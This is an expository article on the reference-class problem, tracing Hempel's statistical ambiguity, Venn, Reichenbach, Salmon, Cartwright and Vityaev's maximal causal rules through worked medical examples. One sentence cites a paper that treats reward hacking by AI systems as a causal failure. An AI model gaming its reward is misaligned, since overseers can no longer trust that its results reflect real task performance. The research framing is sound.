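# Causal models and the reference-class problem in statistical prediction

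## One person, many groups, conflicting predictions

The reference-class problem is a difficulty in the philosophy of probability and in any forecasting that applies statistics to individuals. To estimate one person's chance of falling ill or of living another ten years, a forecaster looks at how often the event happens in some group to which the person belongs, called the reference class. But everyone belongs to many groups, and the statistics for those groups often conflict. A smoker who runs marathons has one risk of heart disease based on the figures for smokers and another based on those for marathon runners, and a forecaster can't choose between them by arithmetic alone. Causal models, which explicitly describe what causes what, can help the forecaster choose groups defined by factors related to the causes of the outcome. It is less clear whether this solves all or part of the problem,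 or only moves it into the choice of a causal model.

### A patient with two forecasts

The standard medical example comes from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel's 1965 collection *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. A patient, John Jones, has a streptococcus infection and receives penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up after penicillin, so Jones is almost certain to recover. But Jones has one of the few strains that resist penicillin, and those infections hardly ever clear up with the drug, so he is almost certain not to recover.

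Later retellings often make the patient Jane Jones. One of them is by the Novosibirsk mathematician Evgenii Vityaev (2025), in *Mathematics of natural Intelligence*, who separates the laws from the facts:

| | Forecast of recovery | Forecast of no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Almost all streptococcal infections clear up quickly after penicillin | Penicillin-resistant streptococcal infections almost never do |
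| Facts | Jones has a streptococcal infection and received penicillin | Jones has a penicillin-resistant infection and received penicillin |
| Conclusion | Jones will recover quickly | Jones will not recover quickly |

The statistical laws and facts in the table can all be true together, yet they support contradictory predictions about the same case. This is called statistical ambiguity.

Most people immediately favor the more pessimistic prediction, and they have two good reasons. The resistant infections are a narrower group, and resistance explains why the drug fails. The example is easy because both reasons support the same prediction.

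Hempel's 1962 paper *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* shows how to construct a group that gives a conflicting prediction for practically any patient. Suppose that 10,000 people with the infection take penicillin, and that 9,500 recover quickly and 500 do not. Now define a group containing those 500 plus Jones, whose outcome is not yet known. At least 500 of its 501 members, or 99.8%, fail to recover quickly. Judged by this group, Jones is almost certain not to recover quickly. If someone objects that a proper law should not mention Jones by name, the definition can instead use Jones's exact height, weight, age and blood pressure, a combination so rare that the percentage barely changes.

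Nobody would treat a patient based on that group. But the premises are true and the probability is high, so there must be another reason to reject the inference. An obvious candidate is that the group is defined by how people fared, and belonging to it has nothing to do with what makes anyone get better.

### The form of the argument

The notation is short. P(G|F) is the conditional probability of G given F, meaning the share of Fs that are also G:

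P(G|F) = P(G and F) / P(F)

If 200 of 1,000 patients have a resistant strain, and 10 of the 1,000 both have it and recover, then P(recovery | resistant strain) = 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05.

A statistical law is a general statement of the form P(G|F) = r. For Hempel, it had to be more than a tally of past cases. For example, the claim that a regular four-sided die lands on any given face with probability 1/4 can be well supported even if the die is destroyed before anyone throws it, because the claim concerns what would happen over many throws. Similarly, a hospital's records are evidence for a law about penicillin rather than the law itself.

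Hempel gave the name "inductive-statistical" to arguments that apply such a law to a single case:

```
Law:         P(G|F) = r
Fact:        a is F
=========================  [r]
Conclusion:  a is G
```

The double line shows that the premises only support the conclusion, whereas true premises in a deductive argument guarantee it. The number in brackets, r, gives the strength of the support. Hempel counted such an argument as an explanation only if r was fairly close to 1, though he declined to name a minimum.

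Hempel argued that "almost certain" describes how a conclusion relates to particular premises, so it is a mistake to write the conclusion as "a is almost certain to be G", as if near-certainty were a property of the event. Strictly speaking, the two arguments about Jones do not contradict each other, because Jones's recovery is almost certain relative to one set of premises and Jones's non-recovery is almost certain relative to another.

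That resolves the logical puzzle but doesn't help the doctor. When two deductive arguments reach contradictory conclusions, at least one has a false premise, and someone can look for it. The conflicting predictions about Jones both rest on true premises, so the doctor can't choose between them by finding a false one.

Predictions can conflict even when every probability is known exactly. One of Hempel's examples uses 1,000 urns of 100 balls each. Urn 1 holds 99 white balls and one black one, and the others hold only black balls. Someone draws a numbered ticket to select an urn and then draws a ball from that urn. The probability that this two-step procedure yields a white ball is 1/1000 × 99/100 = 0.00099, so white is practically impossible. But if the ticket drawn is number 1, the same draw is also a draw from urn 1, where the probability of white is 0.99. Hempel attributed the conflict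 to the application of probability theory to events and found no flaw in the theory itself.

Conflicting reference classes cause problems for explanation as well as prediction. In Hempel's weather example, a November day in Stanford is warm and sunny with probability 0.95, but a day that follows a cold and rainy one is warm and sunny with probability only 0.2. Suppose 26 November was cold and rainy. We could then explain a warm and sunny 27th by the law for November, and any other weather by the law for days after cold rain, so neither explanation is worth much. Hempel's remedy was the requirement of maximal specificity, which forbids applying a law to a case when some known narrower class containing that case has a different probability.

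### John Smith goes to Madeira

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century, using the example of a fifty-year-old man called John Smith. If eight in ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, Smith's chance of reaching sixty-one, judged by his age alone, is 0.8. But Smith is also an Englishman and has tuberculosis, and each further fact about him puts him in another class with its own death rate.

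Venn thought this fairly harmless when the classes nest inside one another, like men within mammals. A forecaster prefers the narrowest class that has enough people to give stable figures, because its members resemble Smith most. Classes that merely overlap troubled Venn much more. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. Smith is both English and consumptive, so the two classes give opposite predictions about whether living there would help him.

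These figures are consistent with any rate of harm from 0 to 100% among people like Smith, who belong to both groups. Suppose 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives have gone to Madeira, and 100 people are in both groups. To match the figures, the island must have harmed 900 of the Englishmen and benefited 900 of the consumptives. If it harmed all 100 consumptive Englishmen, then it also harmed 800 of the other 900 Englishmen and benefited all 900 of the other consumptives. If it benefited all 100, then it harmed all 900 of the other Englishmen and benefited 800 of the other 900 consumptives.

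In *Hempel's ambiguity*, J. Alberto Coffa (1974) explained Hempel's problem using a case with the same structure. In it, most Texans are millionaires, most philosophers are not, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Neither group contains the other, so the rule "use the narrower one" doesn't help unless somebody has counted how many Texan philosophers are millionaires.

Venn admitted that in practice anyone forced to choose would rely on the lungs, since the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. He added that this choice relies on knowledge that the two tables do not contain. That knowledge seems to be causal, since it is a judgement about which of Smith's attributes affects his health.

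He also noted that an insurance office could charge Smith by either the English table or the consumptive table and still balance its books in the long run, provided the mix of clients stayed the same. But consumptive Englishmen would soon discover that they got better terms by applying as consumptives. As they switched, the makeup of both groups would change and the old tables would no longer be accurate. So a frequency can depend on how people come to join a group, as well as on what its members have in common.

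### Contradictory conclusions and competing numbers

The name "reference-class problem" goes back to Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who tried to base all probability on frequencies. If probability is frequency in a class, a single event has no probability until someone assigns it to a class, and different classes give different values. Carl Hempel, who studied with Reichenbach in Berlin (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Hempel*), reports that Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the safe arrival of a particular scheduled flight, that class might be all past flights by the same airline in similar weather.

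People often confuse Reichenbach's problem of which number to use with Hempel's closely related problem of how to avoid being led to contradictory conclusions. Hempel's ambiguity appears only when the competing numbers make an outcome look nearly certain on one set of premises and nearly impossible on another. If one class gives Jones a 60% chance of recovery and another gives 75%, Hempel's problem doesn't arise, because neither figure is close enough to 1, but the doctor must still decide which number to use.

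Removing the contradictions therefore does not necessarily settle which probability to use. *Don't Forget Imagination!* (2025) calls statistical ambiguity the fundamental problem of probabilistic inference and reports solving it with a kind of causal rule whose predictions never include both a statement and its negation. Vityaev makes the same claim and backs it with a theorem. Such consistency would solve Hempel's problem. Solving Reichenbach's would also require the rules to give Jones a single, correct probability.

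### Seeing the needle and moving it

In his remark about the lungs, Venn relied on causal knowledge without explaining what it consists of. A causal graph is one way to write such knowledge down. It is a diagram of variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started.

Take a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle fall, and low air pressure also brings storms. The graph has three variables and two arrows:

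needle ← air pressure → storm

Suppose the pressure is low on 20 days in 100. A storm follows on 16 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80, and the needle always tracks the pressure. Anyone who sees a low needle should expect a storm with probability

P(storm | needle low) = 16/20 = 0.8

Now suppose a child opens the case and pushes the needle down, on days picked at random. The needle is low, but the air pressure is whatever it would have been anyway, and storms arrive at their ordinary rate of 20 days in 100:

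P(storm | do(needle low)) = 20/100 = 0.2

The expression do(x) stands for an intervention, in which someone sets a variable to the value x from outside instead of just observing that value. In the graph, the child's push deletes the arrow from air pressure to the needle and leaves the other arrow in place.

Both sets of days fit the description "days with a low needle", but one has four times as many storms as the other. A forecaster who knows only the description cannot tell which rate applies. Venn's insurers had a similar problem once their clients began choosing their own table.

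Vityaev, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, reduces causality to prediction and explanation. His causal rules therefore seem to concern what we can predict from observing a variable, rather than what would happen if we intervened on it.

"Causal AI" is a loose name for systems that learn or use explicit models of cause and effect, rather than only associations in data. *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (2020) called the move from associational to causal argument an important next step for the field. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes much further and treats hallucination, reward hacking and failure under changed conditions as causal failures, each with a statistical remedy.

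### Three questions about one patient

Jones's case contains three different questions, and a class that suits one of them may be wrong for another.

The doctor may want to forecast how likely Jones is to recover, given everything known about Jones, including the penicillin. This forecast is an ordinary conditional probability. It can use any attribute that improves the prediction, whether or not that attribute affects recovery, just as a barometer reading helps predict a storm without causing it.

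Or the doctor may still be deciding what to prescribe. Then the comparison is between P(recovery | do(penicillin)) and P(recovery | do(some other drug)) for patients like Jones. Hospital records can mislead here, because if doctors save one drug for their sickest patients, those patients will have done badly for reasons unrelated to the drug.

If Jones takes penicillin and recovers, Jones may ask whether the recovery would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the same illness both with and without the treatment. Hempel offered his argument form as an explanation of why a patient got better, but it does not address this question. Its law gives the recovery rate only among people who took penicillin. If nearly all of these infections cleared up without treatment, the argument would still hold, even though the penicillin had not caused the recovery.

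The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges these kinds of questions on a ladder, with prediction from observation at the bottom, intervention above it and "what would have happened" at the top. An answer on a lower rung generally leaves several answers open on a higher one. For example, a century of needle and storm records that omits air pressure fits the theory that needles cause storms as well as it fits a common cause behind both. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures this by counting, within a given family of models, the distinct higher-rung answers that fit a single lower-rung answer. The logarithm of that count, up to a constant, is a lower bound on the extra information needed, in the worst case, to specify the higher-rung answer. Someone could get that information for the barometer in a few weeks by moving the needle and recording whether storms follow, but no experiment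 can show what would have happened to Jones without the penicillin he has already taken.

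## The narrowest class and the homogeneous class

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers tried to choose reference classes using frequencies and logic alone, without an explicit model of causes. They revised their rules repeatedly to fix problems, and the last revisions reintroduced causes.

### Reichenbach's rule

Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". His student Wesley Salmon objected in *Statistical Explanation* (1971) that narrowness and reliability conflict. A narrower class usually has fewer cases, so its statistics are less reliable.

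Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients with Jones's infection, 30% of whom relapsed. Only 40 of them also shared his age, sex and kidney trouble, and 10 of those (25%) relapsed. The usual 95% margin of error is about ±1 percentage point for the large group and about ±13 for the small one. Whether Jones's forecast should be 30% or 25% depends on how wide a margin still counts as reliable, which the rule doesn't specify. Reichenbach knew this and thought that practical considerations often decided the matter. He used the term "weight" rather than "probability" for the number assigned to a single event on the basis of its class.

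The vagueness can make forecasts change sharply for no good reason. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which 70% to 80% of birds chirp, but the share of magpies that chirp is known only to be between 0% and 99%. Based on the narrowest class, the probability that a magpie called Tweety chirps is between 0 and 0.99, which is nearly useless. If the upper figure were 100%, the magpie range would contain no information, and the forecaster could ignore it and use the much better figure for birds. The philosopher Henry Kyburg added a rule for such cases, under which the forecaster uses the wider class if its figures are more precise and don't contradict those for the narrower one.

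Narrowness also ranks two classes only if one lies inside the other, so it can't choose between Venn's Englishmen and consumptives.

Even when the rule picks a class, the resulting weights may not obey the laws of probability, as Hempel (1968) noted in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*. Suppose the only good figures on fatal heart attacks are for smokers of Smith's age, 2% of whom die that way each year. The only good figures on deaths from all other causes are for Englishmen of his age, 1% of whom die from them each year, and the only good figures on deaths of any kind are for consumptives, 10% of whom die each year. Smith's weights for the two kinds of death then add up to 3%, but his weight for dying of any cause is 10%.

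### Hempel's requirement

Hempel began in 1962 with Carnap's requirement of total evidence, the principle that a forecaster should judge a conclusion by everything known that bears on it. A consistent body of evidence can't make both recovery and non-recovery highly probable, because the two probabilities add up to 1. But nobody had an inductive logic that could calculate such probabilities from everything a scientist knows. Hempel therefore proposed a rough substitute, close to Reichenbach's rule, in which the forecaster uses the narrowest class that contains the case and for which the evidence supplies a probability.

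He saw that the substitute could go badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster knows the law P(G|F) = 0.9999 and knows that *a* is both F and H. There is no law about H, but records show that 10,000 other Hs all lacked G. The substitute still supports the prediction that *a* will have G, because it counts only laws, and a tally of past cases isn't one.

The requirement of maximal specificity came next. Let K be the set of all statements that people accept at a given time, whether or not they are true. Hempel assumed that K is consistent and includes everything that follows logically from its members. In his 1968 formulation, an argument from a law and a fact in K explains why *a* is G only if it meets this condition:

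```
Law and fact:  P(G|F) = r,  a is F

Condition:     for every class F1 such that K contains
               "F1 is a subclass of F" and "a is F1",
               K also contains a law P(G|F1) = r1,
               and r1 = r, unless that law is a theorem
               of probability theory
```

The exception at the end covers classes such as "Fs that are G". The probability of G in such a class is 1 by definition, so the class shouldn't disqualify anything.

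Hempel worked through a case of malaria. Jones has caught the malaria parasite, and he also carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene, which protects against the disease. The figures are:

- P(malaria | infected) = 0.9
- P(no malaria | carrier) = 0.95
- P(no malaria | carrier and infected) = 0.95

The argument that Jones should fall ill because he is infected fails the test. Given K, he belongs to a narrower class, infected carriers, where the probability of malaria is only 0.05. The argument that he should stay well because he is a carrier passes, since the probability of staying well is 0.95 for carriers and remains 0.95 for infected carriers.

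Without the third figure, K still places Jones among the infected carriers but has no law for them, so both arguments fail and the requirement yields no number. The same is true of Coffa's Texan philosopher. The philosopher Gerald Massey made a related complaint, that meeting the requirement would take an unreasonable number of laws, one for every combination of things known about Jones. Hempel loosened the requirement in response and offered a proof that the looser version still prevented contradictions. According to Coffa, the proof assumes without justification that K always contains a most specific description of the relevant kind.

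By 1968 Hempel had also decided that he and Reichenbach were answering different questions. Reichenbach asked how strongly to expect an event, while Hempel asked whether accepted laws could explain it. People usually ask for an explanation after the event, when its probability given everything they know is already 1. On this view maximal specificity was not a rule for forecasting, although Vityaev later used it as one.

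### Coffa's objection

Hempel concluded that a statistical argument can be an explanation only relative to some K. Coffa thought this amounted to admitting that there are no statistical explanations.

He compared it with deductive explanation. Someone can have good evidence that an argument is a true deductive explanation, because that term can be defined without mentioning anyone's knowledge. Similarly, people could talk about a "well-confirmed chair" because they already know what a chair is. Hempel's theory has no notion of a true statistical explanation, so the evidence in K can't be evidence that an argument is one.

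Coffa also reconstructed why Hempel might have given up on the true version. An explanation should take account of every relevant feature of the case. Suppose Jones the Texan philosopher was born at the moment a Chinese mandarin sneezed, and that in the long run Texan philosophers born at such moments are rich at a different rate from other Texan philosophers. Then the class "Texan philosophers" omits a relevant feature. If some further property can always split a class in this way, no class is ever specific enough. Hempel's requirement seems workable only because people don't know about properties like the sneeze. People who learned more could lose an explanation without gaining another, and God, who knows everything, would have no statistical explanations.

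Hempel's account also has a logical difficulty. He tried to prove that, for every possible K, his requirement prevents contradictory explanations. Unless omniscience is incoherent, the set of all true statements is one possible K. A successful proof would cover that K too, and so would supply the notion of true statistical explanation that Hempel said was impossible.

The objection is less serious for forecasting, where everyone expects the answer to depend on what the forecaster knows. But if no class is the right one, a forecaster who switches from the class of infections to the class of resistant infections can claim only to be using more information, not to be closer to Jones's true probability.

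Railton (1978) proposed a solution that requires neither maximal specificity nor relativity to knowledge. On his account, a probabilistic explanation describes the chance mechanism that produced the event and doesn't have to show that the event was to be expected. The account applies only where the probabilities measure objective chance, which presumably excludes a recovery rate averaged over resistant and ordinary strains.

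### Salmon's homogeneous class

Another defect of Hempel's requirement was that it let in irrelevant facts. In one of Salmon's examples, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, and narrowing the class further never changes that, so the argument meets the requirement. As Valentino and Freitas (2022) explain in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, Hempel's conditions require an explanation to include what is relevant but not to exclude what is irrelevant.

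Salmon's repair starts with a definition. Within a class A, a property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if and only if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

A partition divides a class into subclasses that don't overlap and together cover all of it. A class is homogeneous for B if no partition of it is statistically relevant to B, leaving aside partitions that nobody could make without knowing which members have B. Salmon's rule is to use the *broadest* homogeneous class that contains the case.

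Take 1,000 patients with streptococcal infections, all treated with penicillin. The table gives the number who recovered, by strain and by hospital:

| | City hospital | Other hospitals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant strain | 8 of 160 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Ordinary strain | 152 of 160 (95%) | 608 of 640 (95%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| All | 160 of 320 (50%) | 610 of 680 (90%) | 770 of 1,000 (77%) |

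The class of all 1,000 patients is not homogeneous. Dividing it by hospital gives recovery rates of 50% and 90%, so the hospital is statistically relevant. Dividing it by strain gives 5% and 95%. But once the patients are divided by strain, the hospital makes no difference, because resistant infections clear up in 5% of cases at both hospitals. In Salmon's terms, the strain screens off the hospital from recovery.

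If no other factor is associated with recovery among the resistant cases, they form a homogeneous class, and Jones's probability of recovery is 5%. Salmon would not narrow the class to resistant cases at the city hospital, because the recovery rate there is the same and the restriction would discard 40 of the 200 cases. In his own example, a forecaster estimating the chance that a man will live another ten years should consider that he is 42, works as a steeplejack and has advanced lung cancer, but not his eye color or license plate number.

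This explains the purpose of Reichenbach's rule. Narrowing the class helps when it changes the probability and is otherwise wasteful. Homogeneity depends on the actual frequencies, not on what anyone knows, so a class can be the right one even if nobody has found it.

Forecasters seldom know whether they have found a homogeneous class. Salmon called a class "epistemically homogeneous" if they know or suspect that it divides further but can't say how, as with penicillin before anyone knows why some infections resist it. He called a class "practically homogeneous" if dividing it would be too much trouble, as with measuring exactly how someone tosses a coin. A determinist would say that in a truly homogeneous class either everyone has the outcome or nobody does, so any forecast between 0 and 1 reflects missing information. Salmon disagreed and pointed to radioactive atoms, because no known property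 shows which of them are more likely to decay in a given period.

Even complete knowledge would not always produce a single answer. Salmon imagined an endless series of draws from an urn in which a quarter of the prime-numbered draws are red and three-quarters of the even-numbered draws are red, with both classes homogeneous. The second draw is the only one in both classes, since 2 is the only even prime, so the combined class has no long-run frequency.

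### Classes that every rule must exclude

All these rules fail if any set of people can serve as a reference class. The narrowest class containing Jones is the class containing only Jones, and its recovery rate is either 0 or 100%, depending on whether he recovers. Small groups cause similar trouble. The philosopher W. C. Humphreys objected that almost any case covered by a statistical law also belongs to some small group. Hempel restated the objection using his malaria example. Suppose that Jones, who has the sickle-cell gene, also belongs to some group of four infected carriers. The share of them who stay well must be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so it cannot be 0.95. The trivial fact that he is in this group would therefore block the explanation of why he stayed well, and similar facts would block almost every other statistical explanation.

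Hempel replied that laws concern kinds of event that could recur indefinitely. He set two conditions for the descriptions in laws. Logic alone must not guarantee that a description fits only finitely many things, which excludes a list of four people, or that it fits some named individual, which excludes "is Jones, or has a resistant infection".

The second condition is meant to rule out gerrymandered classes like the one in Hempel's 1962 paper, which combined Jones with the patients who didn't recover. Bacchus and colleagues give a version about Eric, a patient with jaundice. About 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, so 0.8 looks like the right probability that Eric has it. But he also belongs to the class of people who either have jaundice without hepatitis or are Eric. That class is narrower, and if it is large, almost none of its members have hepatitis. The narrowest-class rule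 then implies that Eric almost certainly doesn't have hepatitis.

Hempel's conditions exclude Eric's class because it names him. They don't exclude the version that replaces his name with an exact height, weight and blood pressure, since logic doesn't guarantee that such a description fits anyone in particular. Salmon's restriction excludes the class however it identifies Eric. He borrowed it from the mathematician Richard von Mises, who allowed only selections that someone could make without looking at the outcome. Nobody can select the jaundiced patients who lack hepatitis without first finding out who has hepatitis.

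A blunter remedy is to ban classes defined with "or", and Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock both adopted restrictions with roughly that effect. But Bacchus and colleagues point out that some of these classes are useful. Tay-Sachs is an inherited disease found in babies from two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a particular area. If the available statistic is that 2% of babies in the two populations combined have the disease, a ban on "or" classes would prevent a doctor from using it.

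Some bad "or" classes mention neither the individual nor the outcome. In 1968, Hempel defined a "fleagaroo jump" as a jump that either is examined before the year 2000 and made by a flea, or is not examined before then and is made by a kangaroo. Every fleagaroo jump on record at the time was a flea's. Even if 90% of those covered less than a foot, that would be no reason to expect the same of the jumps not examined before 2000, which are all made by kangaroos. Hempel acknowledged that the definition meets both of his conditions, and it would also pass a ban on looking at the outcome.

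The Tay-Sachs class and the fleagaroo class have the same logical form. They seem to differ in that inheritance accounts for the disease in both Tay-Sachs populations, while nothing that makes fleas jump short distances also acts on kangaroos.

### All and only the properties that make a difference

Salmon defined relevance purely in terms of frequencies, and the philosopher James Fetzer argued that frequencies can pick out the wrong properties. Suppose that women whose middle initial is a vowel miscarry at a different rate from other women, even after allowing for everything else. By Salmon's definition, the initial is then relevant and belongs in the explanation of a miscarriage, though it presumably did nothing to cause it.

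Fetzer's alternative, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the requirement of strict maximal specificity. An explanation must include all the properties lawfully responsible for the outcome, and no others. He understood the laws as describing propensities, which are the tendencies of individual cases to turn out a certain way. A property H is causally relevant to G among Fs if the tendency of an F to become G is stronger or weaker with H than without it. The requirement excludes middle initials, because they don't alter anyone's tendency to miscarry. It also excludes a flagpole's shadow from an explanation of the pole's height, because the shadow lets an observer calculate the height but isn't responsible for it.

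Coffa reached a similar position and argued that statistical relevance isn't even necessary. If an atom bomb lands on a bridge, but 1,000 kilograms of dynamite bring the bridge down a fraction of a second before the bomb explodes, then the dynamite destroyed the bridge. Yet all bridges hit by atom bombs are destroyed, so the dynamite doesn't change the frequency of destruction within that class. Coffa proposed counting a property as relevant only if a law of nature connects changes in it to changes in the outcome, which would also resolve the case of the sneezing mandarin. He treated frequencies as evidence of such connections.

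This gives Coffa the objective standard he found missing in Hempel, but he postponed explaining its central notion, a lawful connection. A forecaster who wants to apply the standard must know or find out which properties have such a connection.

The strict rule suits explanations better than forecasts. It would exclude the barometer reading, because the needle doesn't cause storms. That does no harm if the forecaster knows the air pressure, but if the pressure is unknown, ignoring a low reading lowers the forecast chance of a storm from 80% to 20%.

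Salmon came to accept that statistical relevance was not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his gradual move toward propensities in the 1980s, and Valentino and Freitas list a separate theory from 1984 in which an explanation cites causal processes and interactions.

The hospital table shows why percentages could not do the job alone. Perhaps doctors send resistant cases to the city hospital, or perhaps patients catch resistant strains on its wards:

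hospital ← strain → recovery

hospital → strain → recovery

In both graphs the strain screens off the hospital from recovery, so either graph could have produced every number in the table. Explaining the recoveries causally requires knowing which graph is right, and that takes information beyond the percentages, such as which strain each patient had on arrival. Jones's forecast is 5% under either graph, but he could have avoided the resistant strain at a different hospital only if the second graph is right.

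## Rules built from probability-raising causes

The philosophers who revised Hempel's requirement disagreed about which facts a law should include, and none produced an accepted proof that laws meeting their revised requirements never contradict each other. Vityaev's main claim in *Solution of the Hempel's statistical ambiguity problem and Causal AI* (2026) is that he has such a proof. He starts from Fetzer's idea that an explanation should include all and only the properties that make a difference. He defines "making a difference" using the work of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who characterized causes by how they change probabilities. His procedure searches for rules built from such causes, and his theorem concerns the best of these rules.

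### Cartwright's definition of a cause

The theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* share the idea that causes change the probabilities of their effects. The simplest version counts C as a cause of E whenever P(E|C) is greater than P(E). *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright 1979) gives a counterexample. Cartwright received a letter from TIAA, a company that sold life insurance to college teachers. People with TIAA policies live longer on average than other insured people, but TIAA acknowledged in the letter that buying a policy would not make Cartwright live longer. Presumably teachers have long lives whoever insures them.

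Her solution was to compare like with like. C causes E if C raises the probability of E in every group of cases that are alike in all the other causes of E:

P(E | C and K) > P(E | K), for every K

Each K specifies which of the other causes are present and which are absent. Twardy and Korb (2004) describe the resulting groups as homogeneous reference classes, so the definition of a cause already contains a rule for choosing classes. K must leave out the steps by which C produces E. If penicillin works by killing bacteria, comparing patients with the same number of surviving bacteria would hide its benefit.

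A hypothetical group of 2,000 patients with Jane Jones's infection illustrates the definition. Half of them receive penicillin, and a tenth of each half have a resistant strain.

| | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, not resistant | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Treated, resistant | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Untreated, not resistant | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Untreated, resistant | 100 | 5 | 5% |
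| All | 2,000 | 910 | 45.5% |

Penicillin raises the recovery rate from 5% to 95% among patients without resistance but makes no difference among resistant patients. Cartwright's definition requires an increase in every group, so under it penicillin doesn't cause recovery in this population, which seems too strict. *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures* (2012) describes a milder measure that the philosopher Ellery Eells considered. This measure averages the difference the cause makes in each group, weighted by how common the group is. Here 90% of patients aren't resistant and 10% are, so the average for penicillin is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81.

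Both versions require a list of the other causes before anyone can test a new one. Cartwright accepted this circularity and concluded from it that causal laws do not reduce to laws of association.

### From a rule to a maximal rule

Vityaev works with a fixed list of attributes, such as "treated" and "resistant", each of which a patient either has or lacks. His 2025 paper builds up the definitions in stages, which in simplified form are:

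```
Rule:               H1 and ... and Hk → G
                    Its probability is P(G | H1 and ... and Hk).

Refinement:         The same rule with further conditions added,
                    if they make its probability higher.

Causal rule:        A rule whose probability falls whenever
                    someone removes one or more conditions.

Strongest rule:     A causal rule that no other causal rule refines.

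Maximally specific  A strongest rule for G with the highest
relationship:       probability of any of them.
```

The search for a maximally specific relationship, or maximal rule, starts with no conditions, so the probability of G is its base rate. It then adds conditions, keeping only causal rules that give G a higher probability than the previous rule did. Different choices of condition produce different branches of a tree. When no branch can be extended, the search selects the rule with the highest probability, though there may be ties.

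For the 2,000 patients, the candidates are:

| Condition | Probability of recovery | Probability of no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| Treated | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Untreated | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Not resistant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Resistant | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Treated and not resistant | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Treated and resistant | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The search for a recovery rule can add "treated", which raises the probability of recovery from 0.455 to 0.86, and then "not resistant", which raises it to 0.95. No recovery rule has a higher probability, so "treated and not resistant → recovery" is the maximal rule. No recovery has two maximal rules, "resistant → no recovery" and "untreated → no recovery", both with probability 0.95. "Treated and resistant → no recovery" also has probability 0.95, but it isn't a causal rule, because dropping "treated" leaves the probability unchanged.

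Jane Jones is treated and resistant. The rule for recovery doesn't apply to her because it requires "not resistant", and the rule about untreated patients doesn't apply because she is treated. Only "resistant → no recovery" applies, so the contradictory forecasts that Hempel worried about don't arise. The broad law that most treated patients recover is still true, but it can no longer be used for prediction because it isn't maximal.

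The ban on idle conditions also excludes the pills in Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills. "Man → not pregnant" already has probability 1, so adding the pills as a condition can't raise it. Salmon would have merged the two rules for no recovery, since all 1,100 patients who are untreated or resistant have the same 5% recovery rate. Vityaev's rules join their conditions only with "and", so he needs two rules to cover these patients.

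### Why maximal rules don't conflict

Theorem 1 in Vityaev's paper states that a set of facts with non-zero probability stays free of contradictions when the predictions of any maximal rules are added to it. His proof uses several lemmas, but a shorter argument shows the main point.

Suppose that "A → G" and "B → not-G" are both maximal, and that a patient can satisfy both premises.

1. Divide the patients who satisfy A into subgroups by all the other attributes except G. P(G|A) is the weighted average of the rates of G in these subgroups. None of those rates can be higher than P(G|A), or the rule wouldn't be maximal. An average can equal its largest member only if all the members are equal, so every subgroup has the same rate. A is therefore a homogeneous class, and P(G | A and B) = P(G|A).
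2. By the same reasoning, P(not-G | A and B) = P(not-G|B).
3. Among patients who satisfy both A and B, the probabilities of G and not-G add up to 1. So P(G|A) + P(not-G|B) = 1.
4. But causal rules have higher probabilities than the base rates, so P(G|A) > P(G) and P(not-G|B) > P(not-G). The base rates add up to 1, so P(G|A) + P(not-G|B) must be more than 1, which contradicts step 3.

The two rules therefore can't both apply to the same patient.

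Step 4 works only if both rules have at least one condition. Vityaev's definitions allow rules with none. If no recorded attribute is related to recovery, then "→ recovery" and "→ no recovery" are both maximal and apply to everyone. His proof avoids this by assuming that every maximal rule has a probability above the base rate.

The theorem also holds only if the facts don't already include the outcome. Of the 900 treated patients without resistance, 45 did not recover. If a forecaster lists "did not recover" among the facts about one of them, the rule for recovery still applies and adds "recovered". The set of facts had a non-zero probability, so this is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Vityaev's proof fails at the step where he improves the rule that produced the contradiction by adding conditions taken from the other facts or their opposites. If "did not recover" is one of those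 facts, the added condition may be "recovered", but his definition forbids a rule from having its conclusion as a premise.

Neither gap matters much to a doctor, who doesn't need to forecast a known outcome and can ignore rules without conditions. The theorem holds once both exclusions are added. It also covers forecasts that use earlier predictions as facts, as long as no prediction contradicts something already observed. But a consistent set of predictions can still be unlikely. Because each class is homogeneous, the probability that all the predictions are true is the product of the probabilities of their rules. Ten predictions at 0.9 each have only about a 35% chance of all being true.

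Where a maximal rule applies, it prevents contradictions and also resolves Reichenbach's question of which probability to use. "Resistant → no recovery" resolves it for Jane Jones because the rule gives her the same probability that a forecaster would get from everything recorded about her.

That answer depends on what the hospital records. If the hospital had never tested for resistance, the maximal rule for recovery would be "treated → recovery", with probability 0.86, and the forecast would be that Jane Jones recovers. The theorem holds for both lists of attributes, although they lead to opposite forecasts. It ensures that rules using the same list don't contradict each other, but it doesn't help in choosing the list.

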